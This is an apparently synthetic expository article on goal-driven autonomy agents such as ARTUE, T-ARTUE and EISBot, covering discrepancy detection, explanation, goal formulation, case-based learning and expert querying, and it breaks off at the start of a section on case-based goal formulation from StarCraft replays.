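# Learning expectations, explanations and goal formulation knowledge in goal-driven agents

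## Goal-driven autonomy and the knowledge that people wrote by hand

An AI planning program takes a description of the present situation, a goal and a model of the available actions, and returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions that should achieve the goal. In classical planning, a person supplies the goal and the program keeps it whatever happens. Goal reasoning drops that restriction. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, uses the term for an agent's continuing deliberation about which goals to pursue, which can lead it to change its goal. He has in mind machines that their operators cannot always reach, such as unmanned underwater vehicles, which may have no contact with people for weeks.

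Goal-driven autonomy (GDA) is a simple model of goal reasoning. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced it along with an agent named ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), and several groups have since built on it. A GDA agent watches for observations that do not fit its plan, hypothesizes a cause, forms a new goal in response, and then chooses which of its goals to pursue next. Each step uses knowledge about the world. Engineers and domain experts wrote that knowledge by hand for the first agents, while later systems learn parts of it.

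### The loop, with a ship in a storm

*Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) defines the model formally. The environment is a tuple Σ = (S, A, F, γ), where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of the agent's actions, and F is the set of exogenous events, which are changes the agent does not cause. The function γ maps a state and an action or event to the set of states that may follow. The agent has no direct access to Σ, only a planning model of it, MΣ, which may be incomplete or wrong.

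The planner receives this model, the current state and the current goal. It returns a list of actions and a list of expectations, one for each action. An expectation is a set of constraints that the state should satisfy after the agent carries out the action. GDA treats the planner as a black box, so any planner that can produce both lists will work.

Powell and colleagues take many of their examples from a naval simulator. A slightly extended version of one illustrates the loop. A ship, ship1, is carrying cargo to a port. Its goal is (transport cargo destination), and its plan is to leave harbour, sail to a first waypoint, sail to a second, and dock. The expectation for the second leg is that the ship will be at the second waypoint, in calm seas, with its cargo aboard.

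The first step is discrepancy detection, in which the agent compares the state it observes after the leg with the expectation. The ship is several miles short of the waypoint and the swell is rising, so two constraints fail. These differences make up the discrepancy d.

Next, the agent uses the state and the discrepancy d to hypothesise a cause e, in this case an approaching storm that is still beyond the range of the ship's sensors. This explanation step matters because a failing engine could have caused the same shortfall, and an agent that guessed the engine would have reason to ask for a tow.

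In goal formulation the agent takes the discrepancy, the explanation and the state and produces a goal, here (sheltered ship1).

The agent now has two goals, so goal management adds the new one to the set of pending goals and ranks them. Shelter outranks delivery for now, so the agent passes (sheltered ship1) to the planner, gets back a new plan with new expectations, and the cycle starts again. Once the storm has passed, the cargo goal returns to the top of the list. If a second ship then calls for help, the right goal is (render-aid ship2), but an agent whose knowledge does not mark the call as an important difference will sail on to port.

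An agent that could only replan would instead have responded to the late arrival by looking for another route to the same port, because reaching that port was its only goal.

### What ARTUE's builders supplied

ARTUE worked in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator the US Navy uses to train Tactical Action Officers in anti-submarine warfare. Like the trainees, ARTUE gave orders to ships, planes and helicopters. The simulator hides part of the state, and new objects can appear in the middle of a scenario.

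ARTUE planned with SHOP2, a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner. An HTN planner starts from a task, such as delivering the cargo, and uses decomposition rules to break it into smaller tasks until only actions remain that the agent can carry out directly. An engineer therefore had to write the decomposition rules as well as describe the actions and their effects, from which the expectations follow. SHOP2 accepts tasks, whereas the rest of ARTUE worked with goals, so Powell and colleagues explicitly assume that every goal can be mapped to a SHOP2 task that achieves it. The agent cannot use a goal that has no such task.

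Detecting discrepancies took the least knowledge, because ARTUE just computed the set difference between the facts it expected and the facts it observed. The only difficulty was getting the right facts into the expectation.

Explanations came from an assumption-based truth maintenance system, a program that records which sets of assumptions support each conclusion and rules out any set that leads to a contradiction. In the example, the agent might consider the assumptions "there is a storm to the north" and "the engine is failing", either of which would explain why the ship is slow. If the engine readings are normal, they contradict the assumption of a failing engine, and the storm remains. The method can only choose among assumptions that somebody has supplied, and it needs rules that link hidden causes to visible effects. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of how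 such agents account for their behaviour, describes the purpose of the explanation step as finding the hidden factors behind a mismatch and addressing them.

ARTUE formulated and managed its goals using rules called principles. Each principle describes a kind of situation, the goal to formulate in it, and how important that goal is relative to others. In the storm example, a principle might have ARTUE adopt the goal of sheltering a ship, with high importance, if there are signs of a storm and the ship is at sea. Experts supplied these rules, which together determined which goals ARTUE could adopt and the order in which it would pursue them.

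Molineaux and colleagues found that ARTUE performed well in the simulator and that each component contributed to the result. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* later evaluated ARTUE more fully, using scenarios from two simulations, against an agent that plans everything in advance and one that replans whenever it meets a discrepancy. ARTUE did better than both on scenarios that required reasoning about unobserved objects and facts or offered opportunities outside the current mission. A fixed goal should hurt performance most in those situations, so the result fits the theory. However, ARTUE's principles came from experts, and Powell and colleagues point out that it cannot respond to situations those principles don't cover.

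### A second agent, built from cases

In the same year, Muñoz-Avila, Jaidee and colleagues (2010) used case-based reasoning instead, in *Goal-Driven Autonomy with Case-Based Reasoning*. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. A case is a stored problem together with its solution, and the case base is the collection of cases that the agent searches. An expert who writes a rule has to state the general conditions under which it applies, while an expert who provides a case only has to describe one situation and what was right in it.

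Everything then depends on how the agent measures similarity. One common method is the weighted nearest neighbour rule, which Powell and colleagues also use. A situation is a set of literals, simple logical statements such as (storm-signs) or (carrying-cargo ship1). Each literal k in a stored case has a weight w(k), and W is the sum of the weights in that case. The similarity between the present situation p and the stored case c is

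sim(p, c) = (1/W) · Σ w(k) · 1[k is in p],

where the sum runs over all literals in the stored case, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The result lies between 0, for nothing in common, and 1, when every weighted literal of the case is present. The agent retrieves the case with the highest value and reuses its solution.

In an invented example of how this can go wrong, the case base holds two cases of four literals each. In the first, there are signs of a storm, ship1 is carrying cargo, and two fishing boats lie to the east; the solution is to shelter. In the second, the sea is calm, ship1 is carrying cargo, and the two fishing boats lie to the west; the solution is to sail on. Now a storm approaches while ship1 is carrying cargo and the boats are to the west. With all weights equal to 1, the storm case matches on two of its four literals and scores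 0.5. The calm case matches on three and scores 0.75, so the agent sails on into the storm. If an engineer lowers the weight of each fishing boat's position to 0.1, the storm case scores 2/2.2, about 0.91, and the calm case scores 1.2/2.2, about 0.55. Knowledge of which details matter is therefore part of the case base, even though no single case contains it.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' agent had two case bases, both built by hand. According to a summary by Powell and colleagues, the agent searched the first for the case whose state and goal were most similar to its current ones, and took its expected next state from that case. If the actual next state differed from the expected one, the agent searched the second case base, which paired discrepancies with goals, and adopted the goal it found.

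For our ship, a record in the first collection might hold "one hour out of port, bound for the second waypoint" together with the position the ship should have reached. A record in the second might pair "behind schedule in rising swell" with the goal of sheltering. As summarized here, the agent goes straight from the discrepancy to a goal without a separate search for causes, so the engineer doesn't have to write an explanatory model. However, if a storm and engine trouble produce the same discrepancy, they lead to the same goal, unless the records describe discrepancies in enough detail to tell the two apart.

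In a multi-agent game, the case-based agent outperformed both a rule-based variant of GDA and an agent that could only replan. The win over the replanning agent is evidence that changing goals helps, but the margin over the rule-based variant may reflect how well somebody filled the case bases as much as any advantage of cases over rules.

### Why experts cannot write all of it

Aha gives the simplest version of the argument for learning. If an agent had a complete function F: S → G, which gives the right goal in G for every state in S that the agent could encounter, it could look up its goal and would have nothing to reason about. Goal reasoning is of interest in environments too rich for anyone to supply this function.

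Some older architectures came close to specifying all of an agent's goals in advance. TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated military aircraft, had a hierarchy of goals encoding doctrine, missions and tactics, along with rules for handling interruptions. Aha notes that, taken to the extreme, this approach would give an agent a complete hierarchy, so it would never have to deliberate about goals, but this would require a complete model. Two hand-built case bases or a set of principles are smaller and more flexible, but they also limit the agent to situations that the people who wrote them foresaw.

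Experts have trouble supplying each kind of knowledge for a different reason. An expert in seamanship may know what to do in a storm but be unable to say how far a laden ship should get in an hour against a given current, which is what an expectation requires. Nobody can list every discrepancy in advance, since a discrepancy is by definition something the plan did not allow for. Even when expert and agent both recognise a discrepancy, the right goal may depend on circumstances the expert has never had to weigh. In *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha say that a GDA agent has to know, among other things, what counts as a discrepancy and how to resolve it, and they propose LGDA, an algorithm that acquires this knowledge as cases.

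A planner can compute expectations from the planning model, but an experiment by Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila, in *Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations in Nondeterministic Domains*, suggests that this does not make them the safest part of the agent's knowledge. They warn that an agent with expectations that are too narrow misses discrepancies and carries on towards a failure, while one with expectations that are too general reconsiders its goals unnecessarily. In their simulation, an agent built a tower of ten blocks while an arsonist set blocks alight at random. Each attempt to stack one block on another was as likely to knock down the whole tower as to succeed. Because actions had several possible outcomes, the agent followed a policy, which gives an action for each state, instead of a fixed sequence of actions.

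The researchers ran four versions of the agent that differed only in what they expected:

- The "immediate" version checked the preconditions of the next action and nothing else.
- The "regression" version checked the conditions that the rest of the policy and the goal still required.
- The "informed" version checked that the effects of its past actions still held.
- The "Goldilocks" version combined informed and regression expectations.

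The immediate and regression versions failed nearly every time because neither could detect that the tower had fallen. The informed version let blocks burn until it needed them, so it had by far the highest penalty, counted as one point for each burning block at each action. The Goldilocks version never failed, and its penalty was well below that of the informed version. All four used the same description of the blocks world, so the differences came from which facts people had chosen for each version to check. People also set the threshold at which the agent reported a discrepancy, which was when an observation made more than half of the policy's remaining branches unreachable. This is one small domain, built to expose such failures, but it shows that a sound planning model does not determine what an agent should expect.

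One clear advantage of knowledge written by hand is that people can read it. A reviewer can see from ARTUE's principles every goal they allow, and the conditions for each, before the agent is deployed. With learned knowledge, the goals and conditions depend on what the agent has experienced. Aha considers goal reasoning particularly relevant to AI safety research, where losing the ability to review goals in advance could matter a great deal.

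Researchers have also continued to develop the hand-written approach. GDA itself provides little guidance on goals that an agent must suspend or revise. Roberts and colleagues addressed this in 2014 with the Goal Lifecycle, in which a goal passes through stages from formulation and selection to execution and evaluation. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) builds that lifecycle on HTN planning. It adds explicit expectations about the outcomes of actions to the planning representation, so that the agent can detect discrepancies during execution, and it produces new goals by breaking down higher-level objectives. Using one formalism for both expectations and goal formulation should make them easier to keep consistent, although engineers usually write the HTN decomposition rules.

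### Four things an agent could learn

A GDA agent can learn expectations, explanations or goal formulation knowledge, and Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila list separate lines of research on each.

An agent that learns expectations gets better at predicting what it will observe after an action. For example, it might learn that a laden ship covers eight miles in an hour rather than the ten its model predicted, and stop treating every slow leg as a surprise. Learning expectations changes when the agent reconsiders its goals, but not how it reconsiders them.

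The explanatory model is the agent's set of possible causes and their effects. If the model doesn't include storms, the agent can detect that the ship is late but will always attribute the delay to something else. FoolMeTwice, by Molineaux and Aha, learns models of unknown events from failed explanations.

Learning to choose among known goals means learning which goal on an existing list to adopt in each kind of situation. T-ARTUE, Powell and colleagues' extension of ARTUE, gets this knowledge from an expert. If the list contains only "shelter" and "deliver the cargo", experience or instruction can improve the choice between them but will never produce a new goal such as "render aid to another ship".

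To learn the goals themselves, the agent has to come up with ones that nobody put on the list. This is a much stronger kind of autonomy, and it makes the agent's behavior harder to foresee. With SHOP2, there is also a practical obstacle, because a new goal is useful only once the planner has a way to achieve it.

### Learning from reward

Cases can serve for learning as well as for hand-written knowledge, since an agent that stores a new case after each experience has learned something. An agent with no teacher, however, also needs to know whether a choice turned out well. Reinforcement learning supplies this through a reward, a number that the environment or the designer attaches to what happens. Q-learning is one of its standard methods. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the long-run reward it will collect if it makes choice a in state s and chooses as well as it can from then on. After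 each choice it corrects the estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state in which the agent made its choice, and a is that choice. In most uses of Q-learning, a is an action such as turning left, but it can also be a goal to adopt, with the discrepancy as part of s. The reward that followed is r, and s′ is the state the agent reached. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest current estimate among all the choices a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. It is unrelated to the γ in the definition of the environment above. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The expression in brackets is the error in the old estimate, judged by the latest experience.

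Suppose ship1 sees signs of a storm and its estimates are 5 for pressing on and 2 for taking shelter, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It presses on and loses its cargo, which gives a reward of −20, and the voyage ends, so no later reward follows. The error is −20 − 5 = −25, so the estimate for pressing on falls by 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, from 5 to 2.5. This is still higher than 2, so an agent that always took the choice with the highest estimate would press on in the next storm too.

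For this reason Q-learning agents often use ε-greedy selection, in which with probability 1 − ε the agent takes the choice with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks one at random. Suppose it randomly picks shelter in the next storm. The delay brings a reward of −1, and the ship reaches a state in which the best choice, resuming the voyage, has an estimate of 10. The error is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 6, and the estimate for shelter rises from 2 to 2.6. This is just above the estimate for pressing on, so the agent will now usually take shelter.

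In the simplest setting, with a finite table of states and choices, the estimates converge on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every choice in every state and lowers α at a suitable rate. The state must also include everything that affects the outcome. An agent that cannot tell a storm from a failing engine will learn an average of the values for the two. The agent takes the maximum only over choices already in the table, so if those choices are goals, it cannot add new ones by learning from rewards.

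## Asking an expert which goal to pursue: T-ARTUE

An agent that learns from reward may lose several cargoes before it learns to shelter from storms. If an expert is available, the agent can ask instead. Powell and colleagues built T-ARTUE (trainable ARTUE) to learn this way. It detects discrepancies, explains them and plans as ARTUE does, but it replaces ARTUE's hand-written principles with a case base that starts empty and grows as the expert teaches.

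The approach comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples a teacher should label. A spam filter, for instance, can look through thousands of stored emails and ask about the few it finds hardest to classify. T-ARTUE, by contrast, meets situations in the order the simulator produces them and doesn't know future states, so it can only choose whether to ask about the present one.

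### What a case holds, and when the agent asks

A case in T-ARTUE pairs a problem with a solution. The problem consists of the state s, the discrepancy d and the explanation e, which is the agent's set of beliefs about what caused the discrepancy. The solution consists of the goal g and its intensity i, a fixed level that reflects how important the goal is. Because the explanation is part of the problem, a delay caused by a storm and the same delay caused by a failing engine can lead to different goals.

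The agent uses the weighted nearest neighbour rule to find the stored case that best fits the present problem. A case's similarity is the share of its total weight that belongs to literals that hold now, and every literal starts with a weight of 1. A second formula then adjusts the result for intensity, so that an urgent goal in a poorly matching case is not chosen over a less urgent goal in a closely matching one. The agent adopts the goal of the highest-scoring case unless it decides to consult the expert first.

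That decision is partly random. The probability of a query grows with 1 − sim, where sim is the adjusted similarity of the best match. If the probability were equal to 1 − sim, the agent would query the expert one time in ten when the best match was 0.9, and seven times in ten when it was 0.3. The expert's answer is very useful when the best match is poor, because the stored goal then comes from a dissimilar situation and is little better than a guess. When the match is close, the expert would probably repeat an answer the agent already has.

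This rule uses similarity to an old case as a measure of confidence. But high similarity only means that the heavily weighted facts of the old case hold again. Those facts may not have been the relevant ones, and the goal in the case may have been wrong.

### Two kinds of question

The simpler question is a goal selection query. The agent shows the expert a full description of the current state and the types of goal its planner accepts, and the expert replies with one goal. For example, at the first signs of a storm, the agent would list the known vessels with their positions and speeds, and the expert might answer (sheltered ship1). The expert can fill in any ship or place, so the number of possible answers is unlimited, but the expert cannot add new types of goal to the fixed list.

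Each answer becomes a new case, but a raw case is hard to match to later situations. A problem contains between 40 and 70 literals, most of them details such as the position or speed of a vessel, and typically only one to five are enough to identify when the goal applies. In a case with 50 literals of equal weight, (storm-signs) contributes only 0.02 to the similarity. When the next storm arrives, the vessels have moved, so the agent fails to recognise the storm. If it asks the expert again, it stores another case much like the first.

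Once T-ARTUE has several cases with the same goal, it can look for what they have in common, turn this into rules, and ask the expert which rules are correct. Powell and colleagues call this question a generalization confirmation query. The agent finds the rules with Apriori, a 1994 data-mining algorithm that searches for combinations of items that often occur together. Here the items are literals, and a combination counts as frequent if it appears in at least three cases.

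Suppose the agent has three cases with the goal (sheltered ship1). All three contain (storm-signs) and (carrying-cargo ship1), and two of them also contain (at-x helicopter1 35), which gives the helicopter's east-west position. Apriori first counts single literals. It keeps the storm signs and the cargo, which appear three times each, and drops the helicopter's position, which appears only twice. It then pairs the two remaining literals and finds that the pair also appears in all three cases. No larger combination is possible, so the search ends. Apriori can build each round from only the combinations it kept in the previous one, because a combination cannot be frequent if any part of it is rare. Without this shortcut, the agent would have to check all of the roughly 10¹⁵ subsets of 50 literals.

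T-ARTUE makes its rules from the longest frequent combinations, so in this example it would propose "if there are signs of a storm and ship1 is carrying cargo, shelter ship1". An experienced sailor would object that an empty ship should shelter too. The agent makes this error because it searches only among cases that share a goal, so it finds whatever the storm cases have in common, including facts that are just as true in calm weather. Because a rule needs only three cases, it can also include coincidences. If the helicopter had been at the same position in all three storms, the rule would have included that position.

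The expert can confirm some of the rules or reject them all. If the expert rejects them all, he or she has to supply a goal and an intensity, and the agent stores another case. T-ARTUE uses confirmed rules to adjust the weights in its cases, but still selects goals by similarity, not by the rules themselves.

### Criticism, and how the helicopter loses its influence

The agent starts both of these exchanges, but the expert starts the third kind, goal selection criticism, after a trial is over. The expert asks the agent to justify its decisions over a period of the trial, the agent lists the states it met and the goals it chose, and the expert marks the mistakes. Navy instructors can review human trainees' decisions in much the same way. Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues (2009) report in *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* that the simulator records trainees' solutions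 so that instructors can review them later.

In one type of criticism, the expert recommends a different goal. In one training scenario, the agent has to rescue a foundering vessel before heading for port. An inexperienced T-ARTUE does not recognise that the rescue is complete, because (rescued ship2) is missing from its cases about sailing to port or has too little weight in them. When the expert points out the right goal, the agent forms rules from the differences between the case it used and the situation it faced, and adjusts its weights to match. Nobody confirms these rules at the time, so a bad rule lasts at least until the expert reviews a later trial.

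The expert can also accept the goal but criticise the reasons for it. Suppose T-ARTUE chose (sheltered ship1) because of the literals (storm-signs), (at-x helicopter1 35) and (at-y helicopter1 49). A helicopter's position should not affect whether a ship seeks shelter, so the expert marks (storm-signs) as the only relevant literal. The agent turns this into a rule and learns from it as it would from a confirmed generalisation.

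It does so by gradient descent, which changes a number in small steps, each in the direction that reduces an error. The agent finds every case that fits at least one of the confirmed rules. For each literal in such a case, the target is the probability that the literal appears in the confirmed rules, and the error is the squared difference between the literal's weight and that target. Here (storm-signs) has a target of 1, which its weight already meets, and the helicopter's coordinates have a target of 0. Powell and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.6. If each step closes 60% of the gap, and the case contains only these three literals, the numbers change as follows.

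| Steps | Weight of each helicopter literal | Similarity in a storm, helicopter elsewhere | Similarity in calm weather, helicopter at the old position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Before the correction, the storm case matches a calm day with the helicopter in its old position better than it matches a storm with the helicopter somewhere else. After three steps, it matches the storm much better than the calm day. The agent also has less reason to ask about the next storm, since its best match is now close to 1.

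### Training in two naval scenarios

Powell and colleagues tested T-ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox on two scenarios. In Sub Hunt, the agent had to respond to a nearby ship in distress, submarines and underwater mines. In Iceberg, it had to deal with a fast-approaching storm, a forming iceberg and a sinking vessel. Each training run consisted of 30 trials of one scenario, each with randomly generated conditions. The researchers repeated the run ten times per scenario with different random seeds.

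The researchers compared T-ARTUE with ARTUE, which faced the same conditions with its expert-written principles, and treated ARTUE's performance as the optimum. They used oracles instead of a human expert. These were programs that answered T-ARTUE's queries automatically. In the main experiment, the oracle also criticised every mistake.

T-ARTUE started with an empty case base, whereas ARTUE used goal knowledge written by experts. T-ARTUE reached 90% of ARTUE's performance after 5 trials in Sub Hunt and after 15 in Iceberg, and it stayed at that level.

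The number of questions follows a different pattern. In Iceberg, where the agent learned more slowly, it asked an average of 11.2 questions per training run. It asked 90% of them in the first ten trials, about one per trial, and only about one in the remaining twenty. The agent had almost stopped asking before it reached the 90% mark at trial 15, so criticism probably accounts for much of the later improvement.

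In Sub Hunt, T-ARTUE asked 26.9 questions on average and spread them more evenly, even though it was performing well after five trials. Powell and colleagues left the cause for later research. The positions of submarines and mines may have varied so much that even a correct case was rarely a close match. If so, the agent kept asking questions whose answers it already had.

Watching every trial and correcting every error takes a lot of an expert's time, so the researchers also repeated the experiments with the probability that the oracle criticised a wrong goal set to 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. With less criticism, T-ARTUE took longer to reach a given level of performance, but its long-term performance did not suffer badly as long as it received some. This makes sense if the agent tends to repeat its mistakes, because even at a probability of 0.2, the chance that the same mistake goes uncorrected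 ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Without any criticism, the agent sometimes never performed well and could even fail catastrophically. Powell and colleagues trace this to an incorrect assumption, made early in training, that the queries could not correct. The rule for asking questions suggests how this can happen. If nearly all the weight in a case has settled on the wrong literal, the case matches almost perfectly whenever that literal is true, so the agent adopts the wrong goal and has almost no chance of asking about it. The queries expose only gaps in the agent's knowledge, so someone who relied on them to predict its goals would miss this kind of error. To correct it, someone has to look at what the agent did when it did not ask for help.

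The paper concludes that guaranteeing good performance requires a highly attentive expert, a more cautious view than the results with partial criticism might suggest. It describes a plan to improve the generalisation algorithm so that the expert could be less attentive.

### What the oracles leave untested

An oracle can easily process 50 literals and answer repeated questions without tiring. A person would have to read the same description while a storm approaches, choose a goal, and give its importance a number consistent with those from earlier trials. People may also confirm a rule because it sounds plausible. A busy officer might accept the rule about storms and cargo above because it gives the right answer in every case the officer has just seen. Two officers might also disagree about whether to rescue a vessel or hunt a submarine first, and T-ARTUE has no method for reconciling their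 answers.

Lowering the probability of criticism simulates an expert who overlooks mistakes, but not one who criticises a correct decision or blames the wrong literal. Such errors could do more damage than missed criticism, because the agent would adjust its weights in the wrong direction and then become more confident.

Powell and colleagues do not describe how they built the oracles. If the oracles' answers came from something like ARTUE's principles, the experiment shows that T-ARTUE can recover, through questions and corrections, knowledge that someone has already written down. But the main reason to learn from experts is that they can apply knowledge to a concrete situation that they have trouble stating as a general rule. It is still unknown whether T-ARTUE can learn this kind of knowledge from a person by asking questions, or whether answering them takes less time than writing the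 principles. The query counts are not enough to compare the time required, because they leave out the work of reviewing trials and criticising decisions.

The agent was also trained and tested in the same scenario, and no experiment moved an agent trained in Iceberg to Sub Hunt. Aha describes T-ARTUE as a way of acquiring a function that maps states to goals, but 30 trials of Iceberg cover only a small part of that function. The simulator's opponents were probably not very demanding either. In the version that Auslander and colleagues connected to their planning agent, computer-controlled units tended to follow preset paths until they came within range of one of the trainee's ships, and then might fire a torpedo. Predictable opponents make it easier for an agent to reuse old cases.

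### A goal selector modelled on Watson

T-ARTUE needs a teacher who responds while it learns, but sometimes there is only a record of past judgements and no way to question whoever made them. In *Case-Based Goal Selection Inspired by IBM's Watson* (2013), Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila studied whether cases could reproduce such judgements in Wargus, a real-time strategy game between two armies.

Watson is a question-answering program that beat two former champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In its final stage, thousands of scoring functions each rate how well a piece of evidence supports a candidate answer. Watson combines the ratings using weights learned from old questions and picks the answer with the highest total. Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila replaced the answers with goals and the textual evidence with features of the game. The agent can then use any information in the game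 state to choose a goal, even if its planner works with a much simpler description, but somebody has to write the scoring functions.

They wrote three functions. One measures the distance between the armies, and another estimates how much water lies between them. The third compares the number of ranged units, such as archers, with the number of melee units, which fight hand to hand. Each function scores each of seven goals from 0 to 7, and the system adds up each goal's scores without weighting them. In one scenario, the armies were far apart, melee units outnumbered ranged ones, and a wide land passage connected the two sides. The scores were as follows.

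| Goal | Distance | Ranged to melee | Water to land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huddle (gather around the army's centre) | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Closest Distance (attack the nearest enemy) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Half Ranged Passive (half the ranged units hold position) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ranged Passive (all ranged units hold position) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Passive (all units hold position) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
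| High Range (attack ranged enemies first) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread Out (leave gaps between units) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system therefore chose Huddle. The learner did not see how the functions worked. It stored one case for each decision, with a few features of the game, the winning goal and that goal's score. Faced with a new scenario, it retrieved the most similar case and adopted its goal. Its measure of similarity was

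sim = 1 − ¼·ΔW/Wmax − ¼·ΔL/Lmax − ½·(1/K)·Σ ΔUᵢ/Umax,

where ΔW and ΔL are the differences in the number of water and land tiles, ΔUᵢ is the difference in the number of units of type i, K is the number of unit types, and each maximum scales its difference to a common range. People chose the weights of ¼, ¼ and ½, and they stayed fixed, whereas T-ARTUE's weights change with everything the expert confirms or criticises.

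The researchers built 48 scenarios by hand from six terrain layouts, each with eight combinations of units. They filled the case base with 5 to 40 randomly chosen scenarios and tested it on the rest, averaging the results over five rounds for each size. Agreement with the scoring system rose with the number of cases and approached 70%, compared with about 14% for a random choice among seven goals.

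That comparison somewhat overstates how well the learner did. The scoring system chose three of the goals (Closest Distance, Spread Out and Huddle) much more often than the others, so always guessing the most common goal would do better than 14%. The scenarios also included pairs with the same terrain and only slightly different armies, so a test scenario often had a very similar case in the case base. But the learner had much poorer information than the system it imitated. Two of the three scoring functions depend on where the units stand, and the cases recorded only totals. The learner could not distinguish two armies facing each other across a river from the same armies on the same bank, which may explain some of the disagreement.

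The learner did not always score worse when it disagreed with the scoring system. In the scenario above, it retrieved a case with the same terrain but a different number of units, adopted Spread Out instead of Huddle, and did slightly better. With the largest case base, the learner scored at least as well as the scoring system in 70% of the scenarios against an opponent that always attacked the nearest enemy. Some of these results were uninformative ties, because in one group of eight scenarios both systems mostly chose the opponent's own strategy and drew. The scoring functions that the learner learned from were also imperfect, and Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila acknowledge that high accuracy would require better weights and a better set of functions.

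Their selector is only part of a GDA agent. It chooses a goal once, at the start of each battle, and its cases contain neither discrepancies nor explanations. They suggest connecting it to the goal management step, where its scores could update the priorities of pending goals, though the agent would then have to reconcile those scores with the existing priorities. They also envisioned human experts teaching the case base by labelling records of past games with the goals they had pursued and a score for each. In the experiment, however, all the scores came from the three hand-written functions.

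## Learning expectations, explanations and goals from recorded StarCraft games

Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila hoped that experts would one day label old games with the goals pursued in them. A group at the University of California, Santa Cruz had already avoided the need for labels by treating whatever a player went on to build as that player's goal.

The group worked on StarCraft, a real-time science fiction strategy game in which each player runs an economy, raises an army and tries to destroy everyone else. Players see little of the map beyond their own units, so they send out scouts and infer the opponent's strategy from what the scouts find. The game can save a replay, a recording of a whole match. Weber and Mateas (2009) point out that professional players study an opponent's replays before an important match, so people were already using these recordings to learn what opponents tend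 to do.

### The hand-written agent of 2010

Weber, Mateas and Jhala (2010), in *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft*, describe EISBot, a GDA agent whose rules they wrote themselves. In their example of how it should work, the agent has decided to build ranged ground units. This strategy beats most early armies but fares badly against an opponent who quickly makes cloaked units, which are invisible without special detectors. The agent therefore expects not to see any. If a scout finds a building that makes cloaked units possible, the agent concludes that the opponent is pursuing them and adopts the goal of building detectors.

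EISBot played Protoss, one of the game's three races. Its authors used ABL, a language in which a programmer writes many small behaviours, each with the conditions under which it runs, and the program runs them side by side. The knowledge for GDA fitted into three short lists:

- Five events counted as discrepancies. The opponent might produce a new type of unit, put up a new type of building, found another base or attack, or the balance of forces might shift.
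- Seven explanations were available. The opponent could be advancing its technology, expanding, or making air units, cloaked units or detectors, and either side could have the stronger force.
- Four goals were possible: attack, retreat, expand, or carry out one of five strategies, such as massing basic infantry or building aircraft.

Simple rules connected the lists. For example, a lurker egg hatches into a unit that can hide, so by one rule the agent inferred from seeing an egg that the opponent was making cloaked units, and by another it responded with detectors. An explanation could also lead to two goals. If the agent believed it had the stronger force, it would both attack and expand. It could hold one active goal at each of three levels (strategic, economic and tactical), so it could found a new base during an attack but could not attack two places at once.

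These five detectors are a weak form of expectation, because EISBot kept the same ones on throughout the game and did not compute what it should see next. One of them fired each time EISBot saw a unit type for the first time, even a type that every opponent builds. At the strategic level, the explanation rules then discarded anything that did not threaten the current strategy.

Weber and colleagues tested EISBot in 300 games against StarCraft's built-in AI, 20 for each combination of map and enemy race. EISBot won 73%.

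| Map, from best to worst | All races | Against Terran | Against Zerg | Against Protoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbreak Ridge | 85% | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| Tau Cross | 77% | 95% | 70% | 65% |
| Python | 75% | 90% | 70% | 65% |
| Destination | 70% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Andromeda | 58% | 65% | 45% | 65% |
| All maps | 73% | 86% | 69% | 64% |

EISBot did best against Terran, where the built-in opponent follows a single fixed script. It did worst on Andromeda, where the bases are far apart and ramps make them easy to defend. The researchers attributed its trouble with ramps to missing behaviours for moving units as a group. So a good part of the variation was related to how well EISBot carried out its goals, and choosing better goals would not have removed it.

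Weber and colleagues also entered EISBot on a ladder server, where people play ranked matches. It won 37 of 100 games and finished above 48% of the players. This ranking somewhat overstates its skill. EISBot rose from 1,000 points to 1,182 despite losing 63 games, so an average win must have added far more points than an average loss took away, and a player could climb just by playing a lot. The researchers thought the agent's ability to adapt showed best when people played it repeatedly. They mention two players who beat EISBot and then lost the next game, but an agent that wins 37% of its games will produce such pairs without adapting.

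Neither experiment included a version of EISBot without GDA, so the win rates show that a GDA agent can play a complete game of StarCraft but don't measure how much GDA contributes. The authors considered their lists of rules small and named two alternatives to writing them by hand: predicting the opponent to explain events, and learning from demonstrations which goals to pursue. They had combined the two by 2012.

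### A goal is where the expert went next

Weber and Mateas had already trained models on replays to recognise which build order an opponent was following. A build order is the sequence in which a player adds buildings and unlocks units, usually to suit a particular strategy, such as an early rush with cheap troops. The models could anticipate an opponent, but according to the project page for EISBot, their developers had to know every strategy in advance, which is also the weakness of a fixed goal list.

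Case-based goal formulation, the group's next method, needs no names for strategies. It works in four steps:

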